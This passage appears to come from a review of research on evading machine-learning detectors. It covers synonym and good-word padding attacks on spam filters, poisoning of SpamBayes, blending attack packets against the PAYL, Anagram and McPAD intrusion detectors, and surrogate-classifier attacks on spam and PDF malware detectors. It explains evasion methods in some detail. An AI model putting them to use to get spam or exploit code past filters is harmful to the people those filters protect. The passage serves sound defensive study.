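The spammer has to know which words the recipient's filter dislikes. Karlberger and colleagues therefore asked first whether different users' filters judge words alike. They argued that this was likely, since spam goes out to millions of people at once and many filters already serve more than one user. They then measured how fast the vocabulary of spam changes, because a spammer's knowledge is of little use if it is out of date by the next campaign. For three public spam archives, they listed the 100 most frequent words in each month of 2006 and counted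 how many were also among the top 100, or the top 200, of another month:

| Archive | Messages | Top 100 in another month's top 100: average (range) | Top 100 in another month's top 200: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Guenter's archive | 127,120 | 81.2% (68–91%) | 94.1% |
| SpamArchive.org | 334,477 | 80.0% (65–95%) | 94.6% |
| TLIQuest | 52,799 | 79.2% (63–93%) | 94.2% |

About four fifths of one month's top words recurred in another month's list, and most of the rest had dropped only slightly in rank. Karlberger and colleagues also cite Sullivan's study of almost 2,500 spam messages from eight domains over two and a half years, which likewise found spam fairly stable over time.

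The table is narrower in scope than the original question. It compares each archive only with itself, so it measures change over time and reveals little about differences between users. It also counts frequent words, some of which (such as "the") may be common in any English text and useless to a filter. It omits ham, although a word's score depends on both spam and ham.

The omission of ham matters less for this attack than it would for padding. Bad words come from spam, which anyone can collect, unlike Graham's private good words. A word's spam probability depends on its shares of spam and ham, as in Graham's filter. If a word occurs in 20% of everybody's spam and 1% of one user's ham, its probability for that user is 0.20/0.21, or 0.95. If it occurs in 3% of another user's ham, the probability is still 0.87. It would fall below 0.60 only if the word occurred in more than 13% of a user's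 ham. A mortgage broker might receive legitimate mail containing "mortgage" that often, but few other people would.

The replacement word is also easier to choose than a good word for padding. It only has to be a weaker sign of spam than the original word, and a synonym that rarely appears in the filter's training data usually is.

### Synonyms chosen with one filter and tried on three

Karlberger and colleagues trained the Bayesian component of SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, on about 18,000 spam messages from Guenter's archive and 12,000 legitimate messages from two public collections. Their program looked up every word of a spam message in the resulting database. When a word's spam probability exceeded a set limit, the program searched WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, for a synonym or a more general term with a lower probability. Other software tried to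 identify the word's meaning in the sentence.

The program's synonyms were sometimes awkward. In a diet advertisement reprinted in the paper, "lose weight" became "drop off weight" and "products" became "merchandises". Elsewhere the program gave "locomote" as a synonym for "go". Brand names such as "Viagra" have no synonyms, so in one version of the test the program disguised the remaining words most associated with spam by replacing a letter with a similar-looking character.

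The test spam was 100 messages drawn at random from Guenter's archive for May 2007, with all headers removed except the subject line. Karlberger and colleagues ran the original and altered messages through SpamAssassin and DSPAM, another open-source filter, on their own machines. They also sent them to a newly created Gmail account. The table gives the number of messages, out of 100, that each filter failed to recognise as spam:

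| Words replaced | Choice of synonym | Letters disguised | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Above 60% | Lowest score | Yes | 32 | 56 | 23 |
| Above 60% | Lowest score | No | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Above 60% | Random | No | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Above 80% | Lowest score | No | 30 | 46 | 22 |

All three filters missed more spam under every version of the attack. Since each already missed some of the original messages, the fairest measure is the net increase in missed messages as a share of those it caught before the attack. Under the most effective version, the increase was 31 of 75 messages for DSPAM, or 41%, but 7 of 75 for SpamAssassin and 8 of 85 for Gmail, about 9% each.

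Disguising letters hardly helped. Choosing the synonym with the lowest score in the Vienna database worked no better than choosing one at random, which suggests that the database was useful mainly for identifying which words to remove. At the 60% limit, the program tried to replace an average of 36 words per message and found no synonym for 23% of them. At the 80% limit, it tried to replace only 19 and found no synonym for 29%. The 80% limit still produced three quarters of the rise on DSPAM, 21 extra misses against 28, with roughly half as many words replaced.

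### How much of the rise could be chance

With only 100 messages, a filter's count could differ by several from one sample of spam to the next. A standard check treats the messages before and after the attack as two independent samples and divides the rise by the variation to be expected from chance:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( 2p(1 − p) / 100 )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares missed before and after, and p is their average. A z above about 2 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. For DSPAM, p is 0.405, the expected variation is 0.069, and the rise is 0.31, so z is about 4.5. For SpamAssassin z is 1.1 and for Gmail it is 1.4, so on this test only the DSPAM result is clearly beyond chance.

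The check is too strict in one respect, because it treats the two samples as separate when they were the same 100 messages. A paired comparison counts only the messages whose verdict changed. If the synonyms never caused a filter to catch a message it had previously missed, then seven verdicts changed on SpamAssassin and eight on Gmail, all in the spammer's favour. Seven changes would all go the same way by chance only 1.6% of the time, and eight only 0.8%. But if SpamAssassin had newly passed twelve messages and newly caught five, the same rise of seven would be unremarkable. Karlberger and colleagues published only the totals, so it is unclear whether chance explains the rise on either filter.

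This is unfortunate, because Gmail is the clearest case of direct transfer in the experiment. The attackers did not know its algorithm, its training mail or its other rules. SpamAssassin is the least clear case, because the attack program took its word scores from SpamAssassin's own Bayesian component, apparently the same copy that was tested. DSPAM falls in between, because it did not supply the scores, but the paper does not identify its training mail. If DSPAM learnt from the same 30,000 messages, its result shows that two programs trained on the same mail scored words similarly, and a DSPAM user whose filter was trained on private mail might have been better protected, as Meyer had been with SpamBayes.

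The experiment also lacked a control. Karlberger and colleagues did not replace an equal number of randomly chosen words with synonyms and count the misses again, so they could not show that the database's scores were what carried over. Some of the rise in misses on DSPAM may have come simply from rewriting familiar spam in unfamiliar words.

### The rules that hid the effect on SpamAssassin

SpamAssassin adds up points from many tests and, by default, classes a message as spam at 5 points. In this version, the Bayesian test could contribute anything from −2.6 to 3.5 points, so it could not reach the threshold alone, and the attack could remove at most 6.1 points. Another test checked the links in a message against lists of addresses known from spam, and a single link sometimes added more than 10 points. A message with such a link would still have more than 7 points even if the Bayesian test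 gave it −2.6.

Karlberger and colleagues looked at SpamAssassin's Bayesian scores separately and found a much larger effect. After the attack, the share of messages receiving the highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%, and the share receiving the lowest rose from 10% to 25%. The attack therefore had roughly the same effect on SpamAssassin's word statistics as on DSPAM, which relied far more on such statistics, but SpamAssassin's other tests compensated. The researchers thought the same might be true of Gmail.

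This supports the case that Pu and colleagues had made for using links, but it probably overstates the protection. The messages came from an archive, so the lists may have had time to record their links. Pu and colleagues had criticised such lists for depending on users' reports, which can arrive after many people have received the spam. A spammer who changed links often could stay ahead of the lists for a while, and Karlberger and colleagues regarded synonyms as one part of an attack that would also change links often.

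Two filters can therefore share a weakness in one component and still classify the same email differently. An experimenter who saw only SpamAssassin's final decisions would have concluded that the attack barely transferred.

### One word list against every classifier

The experiment by Jorgensen and colleagues, discussed above for its results on retraining, also provides the most detailed comparison of classifiers under a single attack. They ranked every word in their 36,674 messages by how much more frequent it was in ham than in spam, and took the top 1,000. They then padded half the spam in each test batch, adding to each message up to 500 words drawn at random from this list. They had trained the filters on unpadded mail.

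With each filter's threshold set to give a precision of 0.9, adding 500 words lowered recall (the share of spam caught) from 0.986 to 0.567 for logistic regression, from 0.984 to 0.531 for a support vector machine and from 0.984 to 0.500 for naive Bayes.

Only about half the spam was padded, so those figures understate the attack's effect on padded messages. A filter that still caught ordinary spam at its old rate but missed every padded message would score about 0.49, and naive Bayes scored close to that. Subtracting the unpadded half gives a rough estimate of how much padded spam each filter still caught.

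Their other measure allows a second estimate. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a filter finds a randomly chosen spam message more suspicious than a randomly chosen ham message, whatever the threshold. The published value is the average for the padded and unpadded halves. For logistic regression it fell from 0.981 to 0.702, so the value for padded spam alone must have been about 2 × 0.702 − 0.981, or 0.42. The last two columns of this table are worked out in these ways:

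| Filter | Recall, no padding | Recall, 500 words | Padded spam caught | Chance that padded spam looks more suspicious than ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 | 15% | 0.42 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 | 8% | 0.35 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 | 2% | 0.25 |

A value of 0.5 would mean that the filter could not tell padded spam from ham. All three values are below that, so the filters generally rated padded spam as more legitimate than ham. No threshold could have fixed this without blocking much of the ham.

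Naive Bayes also weakened first. With 100 added words, the same calculation gives 0.48 for naive Bayes, 0.73 for the support vector machine and 0.79 for logistic regression. This order is not surprising, because a word list ranked by frequency ratio suits attacks on naive Bayes.

Most of the added words had no effect. Each filter used only the 500 most informative words in its training batch, and only about 10% of the injected words were among them, so a message with 500 added words had about 50 that counted. The attack succeeded despite this handicap, which is realistic because a spammer does not know which words a filter uses.

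In another respect, the list gave the spammer far too much information. Jorgensen and colleagues built it from the whole collection, which included each filter's training mail, the test messages, and mail that arrived months later. Lowd and Meek had taken their ratio lists from newspapers, newsgroups and other outside text. A list drawn from the targets' own ham can include names and terms peculiar to those correspondents, which Graham thought no stranger could find. The filters also had the same training mail and the same 500 words, so they differed only in learning method. The result is strong evidence that three methods trained on the same mail fail on the same messages, but it tells us little about filters trained on separate mail.

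Jorgensen and colleagues also simulated a spammer with perfect knowledge of the training batch and the chosen features. They added every good word among the features to every spam message. Recall then fell below 0.06 for all three methods.

### A filter that keeps good words apart

All three methods let a good word anywhere in a message cancel a bad one. The filter that Jorgensen and colleagues designed, which blocks a message if any part looks like spam, does not. In its most successful form, it sorts the words of a message into three groups, those typical of spam, those typical of ham and neutral ones, and estimates a separate probability of spam for each group. The probability for the whole message is then:

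P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose the groups have probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.01. The message's probability of being spam is 1 − 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.955. Added good words all go into the third group. Even if they reduce that group's probability to zero, the result is still 0.955, because they don't change the 0.95 in the first group.

With 500 words added to half the spam, this filter's recall fell only from 0.963 to 0.927. By the same subtraction as before, it still caught about 89% of the padded messages. This resistance depended on how the filter divided each message. When Jorgensen and colleagues cut each message in the middle instead, recall fell from 0.972 to 0.673, and to 0.506 when they scattered the good words through the text. With no division, the method behaved almost exactly like ordinary logistic regression.

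Jorgensen and colleagues also trained logistic regression only on spammy words. This made it immune to the attack, but its recall never exceeded 0.723. Good words help a filter recognise ham, and the three-group filter keeps some of that benefit. It performed worse than logistic regression on clean mail, with an area under the curve of 0.946 against 0.981, and overtook it on that measure only when the padded messages contained about 40 added words.

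Replacing words with synonyms would probably work better against this filter than padding did, because it removes words from the group that gets the message classified as spam. Karlberger and colleagues had published their synonym attack the year before, but Jorgensen and colleagues tested only added words.

### The same list against a compression filter

The last filter that Jorgensen and colleagues tested used data compression instead of word counts. Bratko and Filipič, of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, had built it from two compression models, one trained on spam and the other on legitimate email. A compressor saves space by predicting each character from those before it, so a message compresses best under the model trained on similar text. The filter assigns the message to that model's class. Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, singled out this technique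 as particularly promising after an evaluation of 53 filters on 318,482 messages.

By default, the compression filter read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message. Jorgensen and colleagues had added their good words at the end, so the filter missed some or all of them in longer messages and at first seemed to resist the attack well on raw messages. When they let it read 5,000 bytes, recall with 500 added words fell to 0.702, and at 10,000 bytes it fell to 0.627. On messages stripped of most headers and formatting, as the other filters had received them, the corresponding figures were 0.503 and 0.482.

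Again, only half the spam was padded. The unpadded half can account for at most 0.5 of the filter's 0.627 recall, so the filter caught at least a quarter of the padded messages. It also blocked almost no ham. Its precision was 0.999, while the other filters were allowed 0.9, so its recall might have been higher at a looser setting. Headers and formatting evidently provided signs of spam that the added words could not outweigh. On stripped text, the filter did no better than those that counted words.

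This comparison involves the most dissimilar filters in the experiment. A list made by counting whole words also worked against the compression filter, which reads characters and has no list of features, presumably because both drew on the same legitimate mail. Retraining protected both filters. Ten good words in half the training spam were enough to protect the compression filter against any amount of padding from the same list.

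### A poisoning attack and the filters it left untested

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that poisoned SpamBayes with messages containing tens of thousands of words each. When these made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At 2%, they contained over six times as many words as all the other training mail. Nelson and colleagues argued that the attack should also work on Bogofilter and the Bayesian part of SpamAssassin, which use the same learning method and differ mainly in how they divide a message into words, but they tested neither and warned that the effect might vary. Justin Mason had proposed a similar attack with Stern and Shepherd in 2004. In *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason wrote that he had not seen spammers use it since.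 *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces a few real messages that looked suspiciously like the attack. They were full of rare words and advertised nothing.

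## Blending attacks against detectors they were not fitted to, 2006 to 2010

The blended packets of 2006 got past PAYL because their byte frequencies matched an estimate of PAYL's profile. A detector that measured something else about a packet might still flag them. Over the next few years, partly in response to blending attacks, researchers built several such detectors. Some researchers also ran packets made for PAYL against the new detectors, a direct test of transfer that the original experiment had not included.

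### Equal byte counts, different sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive bytes. PAYL counted 1-grams or, in its second version, 2-grams. These three strings show how much a count of single bytes leaves out:

| String | Single bytes | Adjacent pairs | Pairs with one byte between |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabab | 3 a, 2 b | aa, ab, ab, ba | aa, ab, bb |
| abaab | 3 a, 2 b | aa, ab, ab, ba | aa, ab, ba |
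| aaabb | 3 a, 2 b | aa, aa, ab, bb | aa, ab, ab |

A detector that counts single bytes cannot tell the three strings apart. Counting adjacent pairs distinguishes the third string from the other two, but only the measure in the last column distinguishes the first from the second.

Fogla points out that an attack that matches the byte pairs in normal traffic also matches its single bytes. Every byte except the last begins exactly one pair, so the pair counts almost determine the byte counts. The reverse is not true, because byte counts do not record order. Packets fitted to the pair version of PAYL should therefore be more likely to evade the single-byte version than packets fitted to the single-byte version are to evade the pair version. This is only a tendency, because the two versions weight deviations differently and use different thresholds. The Georgia Tech group did not score packets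 fitted to one version on the other.

### A general method with two test cases

The 2006 blending method relied on shortcuts that suited PAYL. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) asked whether an attacker could automatically produce blended packets for any detector in a broad class. They described each detector as a finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows. Each byte of a packet must follow an arrow from the current state to the next. For a detector that counts n-grams, a state records the last n − 1 bytes, and an arrow exists wherever normal traffic contains the corresponding n-gram. If the detector also counts frequencies, each arrow carries a probability. Several published detectors fit this description, including some that check the words or the structure of web requests.

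Blending then becomes a search for an encoding of the attack that the automaton accepts. Fogla and Lee proved that this problem is NP-complete by showing that any method that always solves it could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Solving 3-SAT means finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each involving three variables. In the proof, each variable becomes an attack byte with two possible replacements, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a stretch of the automaton with seven paths, one for each combination of three values that satisfies the clause, and no path for the eighth combination. An encoding that gets through every stretch therefore gives a solution to the 3-SAT problem. Blending stays hard even if the detector tolerates a fixed share of abnormal transitions.

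Neither the proof nor the earlier hardness result for byte pairs protected PAYL. Fogla and Lee ran the single-byte problem through a commercial optimisation program, which took 6.5 seconds on average. For byte pairs they used hill climbing, which starts from a random encoding, repeatedly makes the single change that helps most, and jumps to another encoding when no single change helps. A run of 25,000 steps took about ten minutes. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal packets, the attack needed two packets of 730 bytes to pass the single-byte version and three to pass the pair version.

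These blending attacks targeted only one detector, PAYL, and each was fitted to the version of PAYL it faced. Attacking a new detector of the same class would require a new search for an attack that fits it.

### PAYL's attacks on Anagram

The Columbia University group that had built PAYL accepted that mimicry could easily blind it. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram* (2006), presented a successor that uses longer n-grams, typically of five bytes. There are about a trillion possible 5-grams and only a thousand or so in a packet, so no detector could estimate all their frequencies. Of the distinct 5-grams in 90 hours of traffic to a departmental web server, a third occurred only once. Anagram therefore records which n-grams have occurred and ignores how often. It stores them in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never forgets an entry but occasionally reports one it does not contain. The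 score of a packet is the share of its n-grams that are new:

score = new n-grams / all n-grams in the packet

With a threshold low enough to detect all the real worms and other attacks in the test set, the 5-gram detector flagged 0.006% of normal packets. A version that counted how often each 5-gram occurred flagged 0.089%.

The Georgia Tech group lent its blending program for the next test. Wang and colleagues report that Anagram easily detected every variant of the attack designed to evade PAYL, though they give no separate figures. One would expect this result from the three strings, since the attack's padding was based on byte frequency and not on byte order.

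They then changed the attack to suit Anagram better, padding the packets with long web addresses from the target site, which consist of familiar n-grams. By the formula, this padding works like good words in a spam filter, with no penalty for excess. What limits the attacker is space:

| Packet length | Packets in attack | Room for padding | Remaining bytes | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
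| 418 | 10 | 125 | 293 | 70% |
| 418 | 100 | 149 | 269 | 64% |
| 730 | 10 | 437 | 293 | 40% |
| 730 | 100 | 461 | 269 | 37% |
| 1,460 | 10 | 1,167 | 293 | 20% |
| 1,460 | 100 | 1,191 | 269 | 18% |

The last two columns were calculated from the published padding lengths. Using ten times as many packets freed only 24 more bytes in each for padding, so most of the remaining non-padding bytes evidently had to be repeated in every packet. Longer packets helped much more, because the same 270 to 290 non-padding bytes made up a smaller share of each one. Anagram still detected all six versions, but in the worst case this required a threshold that also flagged about 0.1% of normal packets, roughly sixteen times the rate needed to detect ordinary attacks.

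Wang and colleagues also considered an extreme attack in which each packet carries a single instruction and is otherwise normal. To catch it, Anagram would have to flag almost any packet containing something new, or 10% to 25% of all traffic. They thought this acceptable if, instead of raising alarms, the flagged packets went to a slower, heavily monitored copy of the server, which would then have to recognise the attack. If the copy were 20% slower, diverting 10% of traffic would raise the average delay by 2% according to their formula, although they put it at 1%.

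### A secret choice of bytes

Anagram's second defence was a secret random mask. Each installation draws its own mask, which divides the bytes of every packet into two groups. Anagram scores each group separately and keeps the higher score. An attacker who does not know the mask cannot tell which padding will be scored with which piece of code.

A purely random mask worked badly because it broke up the n-grams, so Wang and colleagues made each stretch at least ten bytes long and kept the larger group to at most twice the size of the smaller. Ignoring the few n-grams cut at the joins, the whole packet's score is a weighted average of the two group scores, so the higher group score is always at least as high. The mask therefore makes an attack look at least as abnormal as before, but it does the same to normal packets, so the false-alarm rate needed testing.

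Over ten random masks, that rate was on average comparable to the rate without a mask, but it varied more, especially for short n-grams. These trials used the ordinary attack traces and show that the mask does little harm to performance on them. Wang and colleagues argued that the mask also helps against blending, but they did not report running the padded attacks against it. They also write that a related scheme for PAYL, with a separate model for each secret group of bytes, thwarted the mimicry attack but added substantial computation. They left the data to a later report.

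The argument assumes that attackers cannot learn the mask before breaking into the machine. An attacker willing to risk an alarm might infer it by sending test packets and seeing which get through, much as Graham-Cumming, and Lowd and Meek, had found good words.

### Many models of spaced pairs

Perdisci, Gu and Lee used a different approach in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection* (2006), and Perdisci, Ariu, Giacinto and colleagues developed it further in *McPAD* (2009). McPAD counts pairs of bytes a fixed distance apart, as in the last column of the table of strings, instead of recording long n-grams. There are 65,536 possible pairs at any distance, so the models stay manageable. When the bytes are adjacent, the features are the same as those of PAYL's pair version. Each distance has its own one-class classifier, which learns a boundary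 around normal traffic without seeing attacks. The detector combines the classifiers' outputs, for instance by majority vote or averaging.

Together, the distances recover some of the information in longer sequences. They also require the attacker to match several models at once. Fogla argues that this is much harder than matching one, provided that matching one model does not also match the others.

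Spaced pairs meet that condition only in part, because all the models depend on the same single-byte frequencies. Bytes far apart in a request are probably almost unrelated, in which case the frequency of a widely spaced pair is close to the product of the two single-byte frequencies. A packet fitted to single-byte PAYL could then nearly satisfy such a model without further changes. Closely spaced pairs should be harder to match, so the protection depends on which distances the detector uses and how it combines the models' votes.

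The McPAD paper reports that the system detected attacks containing executable code very accurately at very low false-alarm rates. Against advanced blending attacks, it kept a relatively high detection rate "in some cases", which implies that blending still worked in others. The detection rate also depends on which model the attacker fitted the packets to. If the packets imitated PAYL's profile, a high rate shows that they did not transfer to McPAD. Testing how well McPAD resists an attacker who knows about it would require packets fitted to its whole set of models.

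### Refitting the attack to Anagram

Stolfo, who had helped design PAYL and Anagram, later helped attack Anagram with full knowledge of how it worked. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009), in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, captured one day of normal requests to two university web servers, about 5,500 to one and 3,700 to the other. They learnt from these requests which bytes tend to follow which, and generated padding with the same patterns.

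Their first method produced text that looked like fragments of web addresses run together. Against Anagram with n-grams of up to three bytes, enough of this padding brought the attack below the threshold. With 5-grams, the padding made the attack look more anomalous, because the method treated the preceding bytes as independent influences on the next one and so produced many five-byte sequences that never occur. The second method reused whole strings from the recorded traffic, choosing those the model rated most typical, and it worked for 5-grams on both servers.

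The attack code took up about 800 bytes, more than half of the 1,500 that fit in a network packet, so Song and colleagues had to split it across at least two packets. They set Anagram's threshold at up to 25% new n-grams, which they considered realistic for some kinds of traffic, but did not state how many normal packets it would flag. This threshold helps to explain why their result differs from that of Wang and colleagues. In the 2006 test, the longest packets were 80% to 82% padding. If the new n-grams were confined to the remaining 18% to 20%, a threshold of 25% would have let those packets through too. Anagram caught them because its operators could use a stricter threshold on their own traffic.

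Keeping the detector's n-gram length secret does little to hinder an attacker who pads packets with whole strings, although Wang and colleagues had hoped it would be a further obstacle. If all of a packet's 5-grams have occurred in normal traffic, so have all its 4-grams and 3-grams. An attacker who is unsure of n can therefore prepare for the longest plausible value.

The same program worked on both servers without adjustment, which Song and colleagues took as evidence that the technique generalises. But it needed a new collection of strings for each server, and they did not try one server's padding on the other or test the secret mask. *A Content-Based Deep Intrusion Detection System* (Soltani, Jafari Siavoshani and Jahangir, 2020) cites the work as showing that blending attacks can defeat n-gram methods. The evidence supports this for attacks prepared for the particular n-gram detector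 they face, but the attacks prepared for PAYL had failed on Anagram.

### Why not model the attacks instead

Most of Song and colleagues' paper argues that defenders cannot get around attackers' imitation of normal traffic by learning what attack code looks like instead. In an encrypted attack, only the short routine that decrypts the code has to stay readable. Song and colleagues generated 10,000 such routines with each of six programs that vary them automatically, and measured how widely each program's output was scattered, on a scale where random bytes score 1. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.96. Some programs left fixed patterns in every routine, but no pattern was common to all six, so a signature learnt from one program's output would not carry over to another's.

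They also searched for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code as these routines do. After several weeks they had found about two million, and the search showed no sign of slowing.

The scatter score is an imperfect guide to how hard a program's output is to detect. CLET scored 0.69 although every routine it produced contained the same nine bytes, which a simple signature could find. Even widely scattered attack code may be separable from normal traffic, which occupies a small and fairly regular part of the possible byte sequences. Song and colleagues recommended modelling normal content, but blending attacks exploit such models, and the group conceded that those based on counting features have "equally troubling deficiencies".

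### When refitting made the attack worse

Blending attacks fitted to PAYL failed against Anagram. This may mean that defenders are safe if their detectors differ enough and keep some details secret. Or it may show only that the attacker had fitted the attacks to the wrong model, and Song and colleagues' success suggests that refitting them may require no more than a day's traffic. An experiment in Fogla's 2007 thesis complicates both interpretations because it compared old and refitted attacks on the same detectors.

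Fogla modified PAYL in several ways. One version combined the byte frequencies into new measures and kept the 20% that varied least in normal traffic. Others used a random half of the original frequencies, a random half of the combined measures, or randomly merged groups of frequencies. Another examined only a random section of each packet. He then measured how many 1,460-byte packets attacks fitted to the original PAYL needed to get past each version. He built the attacker's profile from the traffic of a single host or local network, which is closer to the scenario of the original blending experiment than the whole department's traffic had been.

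Combining or merging the frequencies made PAYL considerably more robust, and in some settings no attack of up to 30,000 bytes got through. Ignoring a random half of the frequencies, or part of each packet, helped only moderately and sometimes made evasion easier, because it could discard the evidence that would have exposed the attack. Making PAYL more robust sometimes made it faster too. Random merging cut the pair version's time to check 100,000 packets from 786 seconds to 172, because it left fewer measures to compute.

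These tests come close to direct transfer, with two reservations. The modified detectors were variants of the original, trained on traffic from the same site. Fogla also found the necessary attack size using scores from the modified detector, which a real attacker would not have. For the random versions, he averaged over ten draws, which gives a typical attack size but not the probability that a given attack will evade a detector whose draw is unknown.

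Fogla also fitted attacks to the modified versions of PAYL, but these matched the detectors' profiles less well than the attacks fitted to the original. The attacker had learnt from far fewer packets than the detector, enough to estimate byte frequencies but too few to reproduce the combined measures, which depend on how those frequencies vary together. Fogla reported the results for the attacks fitted to the original PAYL because they were the harder test for the modified detectors.

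Knowing the new algorithm was therefore not enough to refit the attack successfully. Song and colleagues' attacker could reuse strings copied from normal requests, while Fogla's had to estimate more delicate statistics from a small sample. A larger sample might have reversed the result, but Fogla did not vary the amount of traffic the attacker had.

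## Surrogate classifiers and the naming of transferability, 2006 to 2016

Fogla and colleagues' artificial profile and Graham-Cumming's evil filter were both surrogates, but the researchers had no common word for them or common way to report what the attacker knew. They invented each attacker to suit the detector in that experiment. Over the next decade, specialists in machine-learning security drew up a standard list of what an attacker might know, and trained surrogates to simulate attackers who knew only part of it. Deep-learning researchers came across transfer separately, while trying to understand image recognition, and made "transferability" the usual word for it.

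### What the attacker knows

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a general classification of attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) summarises the scheme and its later extensions. The scheme classifies attacks by whether they use poisoning or evasion, by the harm they do, and by whether they concern a few particular inputs or any that will serve. The harm may be that malicious input gets through, legitimate users lose access, or confidential information leaks. Padding spam with good words is an example of the first harm, and Stern and colleagues' poisoning attack, which makes users lose legitimate mail, is an example of the second.

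These categories leave out the attacker's knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who had every weight, belongs in the same category as a spammer with nothing but a newspaper corpus. Biggio, Fumera and Roli found that earlier researchers had discussed knowledge only case by case, so they divided it into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and any feedback from the classifier. Their list brings out how much the attackers in the early experiments differed:

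| Attacker | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues' spammer | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Graham-Cumming's evil filter | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lowd and Meek's frequency-ratio lists | No | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Lowd and Meek's First-N search | No | Roughly | No | No | Yes |
| Fogla and colleagues' blending attack | Similar data | Yes | Yes | No | No |

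In *Wild Patterns*, their history and survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) group the possible combinations of attacker knowledge under three names. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target system. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but has neither the training data nor the parameters. A black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the outputs. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone who wants to evade a malware detector knows roughly what data it was trained on, and must also know what kind of features it uses, because adding code that never runs, for example, has no effect on a detector that analyzes a program's behavior.

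To simulate a gray-box attacker, the experimenter trains a surrogate on separate data from the same source, designs the attack against it and tests the attack on the target. Repeating the attack with full knowledge of the target gives an upper limit on its success, and the gap between the two results shows how much the attacker loses by lacking that knowledge. Biggio and Roli distinguish surrogate data, where the attacker uses the target's own algorithm on other data, from a surrogate learner, where the algorithm differs too. An attacker may choose a different algorithm even when the target's is known, because some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no smooth score that an attack can reduce by gradient descent.

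### A spam filter attacked through 500 messages

In Biggio, Fumera and Roli's spam test, the attacker had full knowledge of the target classifier and used its weights directly, so the test did not involve transfer. They trained logistic regression and support vector machines on 10,000 messages from the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages, and altered the spam among the next 10,000. Adding or disguising 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the classifier, got all of the altered spam past the filters.

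In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, which first appeared in 2016, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) added a surrogate classifier to a test on the same corpus. They tested whether a filter becomes harder to evade if its designer chooses the vocabulary with attacks in mind. They cut the vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500 and let the filter use subsets of those. In each of five runs, they drew 5,000 messages at random, half of them spam, trained a linear support vector machine on 2,500 and tested it on the rest. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a surrogate on only 500 messages, then changed up to 20 words in each spam message to push the surrogate's score as low as possible. At its chosen threshold, the target filter wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate mail.

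With 20 words changed, the attacker who had only the surrogate could evade the target "almost surely", so the fully informed attacker can have had little advantage at that point. For smaller numbers of changes, Zhang and colleagues plot a curve for each attacker but do not print the values. Their method of choosing words made the filter harder to evade for both attackers.

The attacker in this test had two advantages that a real spammer might lack. First, the attacker knew which words the filter used. With a vocabulary of at most 500 words, a sample of 500 messages probably contains enough examples to estimate most of the important weights. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters had nearly 290,000 features, most of which a sample that small would have missed. Second, the surrogate's mail came from the same collection as the target's. Meyer's test with SpamBayes had already suggested that results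 on public mail may not carry over to a filter trained on one person's inbox.

### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison in 2013, on malicious software hidden in PDF files. A PDF file consists of objects whose types appear as keywords, and the detectors counted how often each keyword occurred. Objects are easy to add but hard to remove without breaking the file, so the attack could only raise the counts.

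The researchers used 500 malicious files from an archive called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web, and split them five different ways into equal training and test sets. Each surrogate learnt from 100 files, a fifth as many as the target, and used the target's decisions as labels. The true labels gave similar results because the targets were nearly always right, so the attack would have worked about as well without feedback from the target. For each target, the researchers trained five surrogates and averaged the results. They set the target's threshold to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

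An attacker with full knowledge of the target could almost always evade a linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker using a surrogate succeeded only slightly less often. A linear classifier gives a keyword the same weight in every file, so the best attack repeatedly adds the keyword that the target weights most strongly as a sign of a harmless file, until its count reaches the experiment's limit of 100. The attacker could add at most 50 keywords to a file, so for many files the surrogate only had to identify that keyword correctly.

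Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Their scores hardly changed far from the threshold, so an attack that tried to lower the score by following its gradient often had almost no gradient to follow. Adding a reward for resembling known harmless files gave the attack a direction, and it then worked much better both for attackers with full knowledge of the classifier and for those using a surrogate.

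The gap is probably small partly because the surrogate closely matched the target. Both used the same features and the same type of classifier. The surrogate's 100 training files came from the test set, which also supplied the malicious files for the attack, so a surrogate may have learnt from some of the files it was later used to alter. Malicious and harmless files came from different sources, a practice Meyer had criticised in Wittel and Wu's spam test, so both classifiers could have used accidental differences between the two collections. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of PDF attacks, concludes that having to learn a surrogate makes such attacks less effective.

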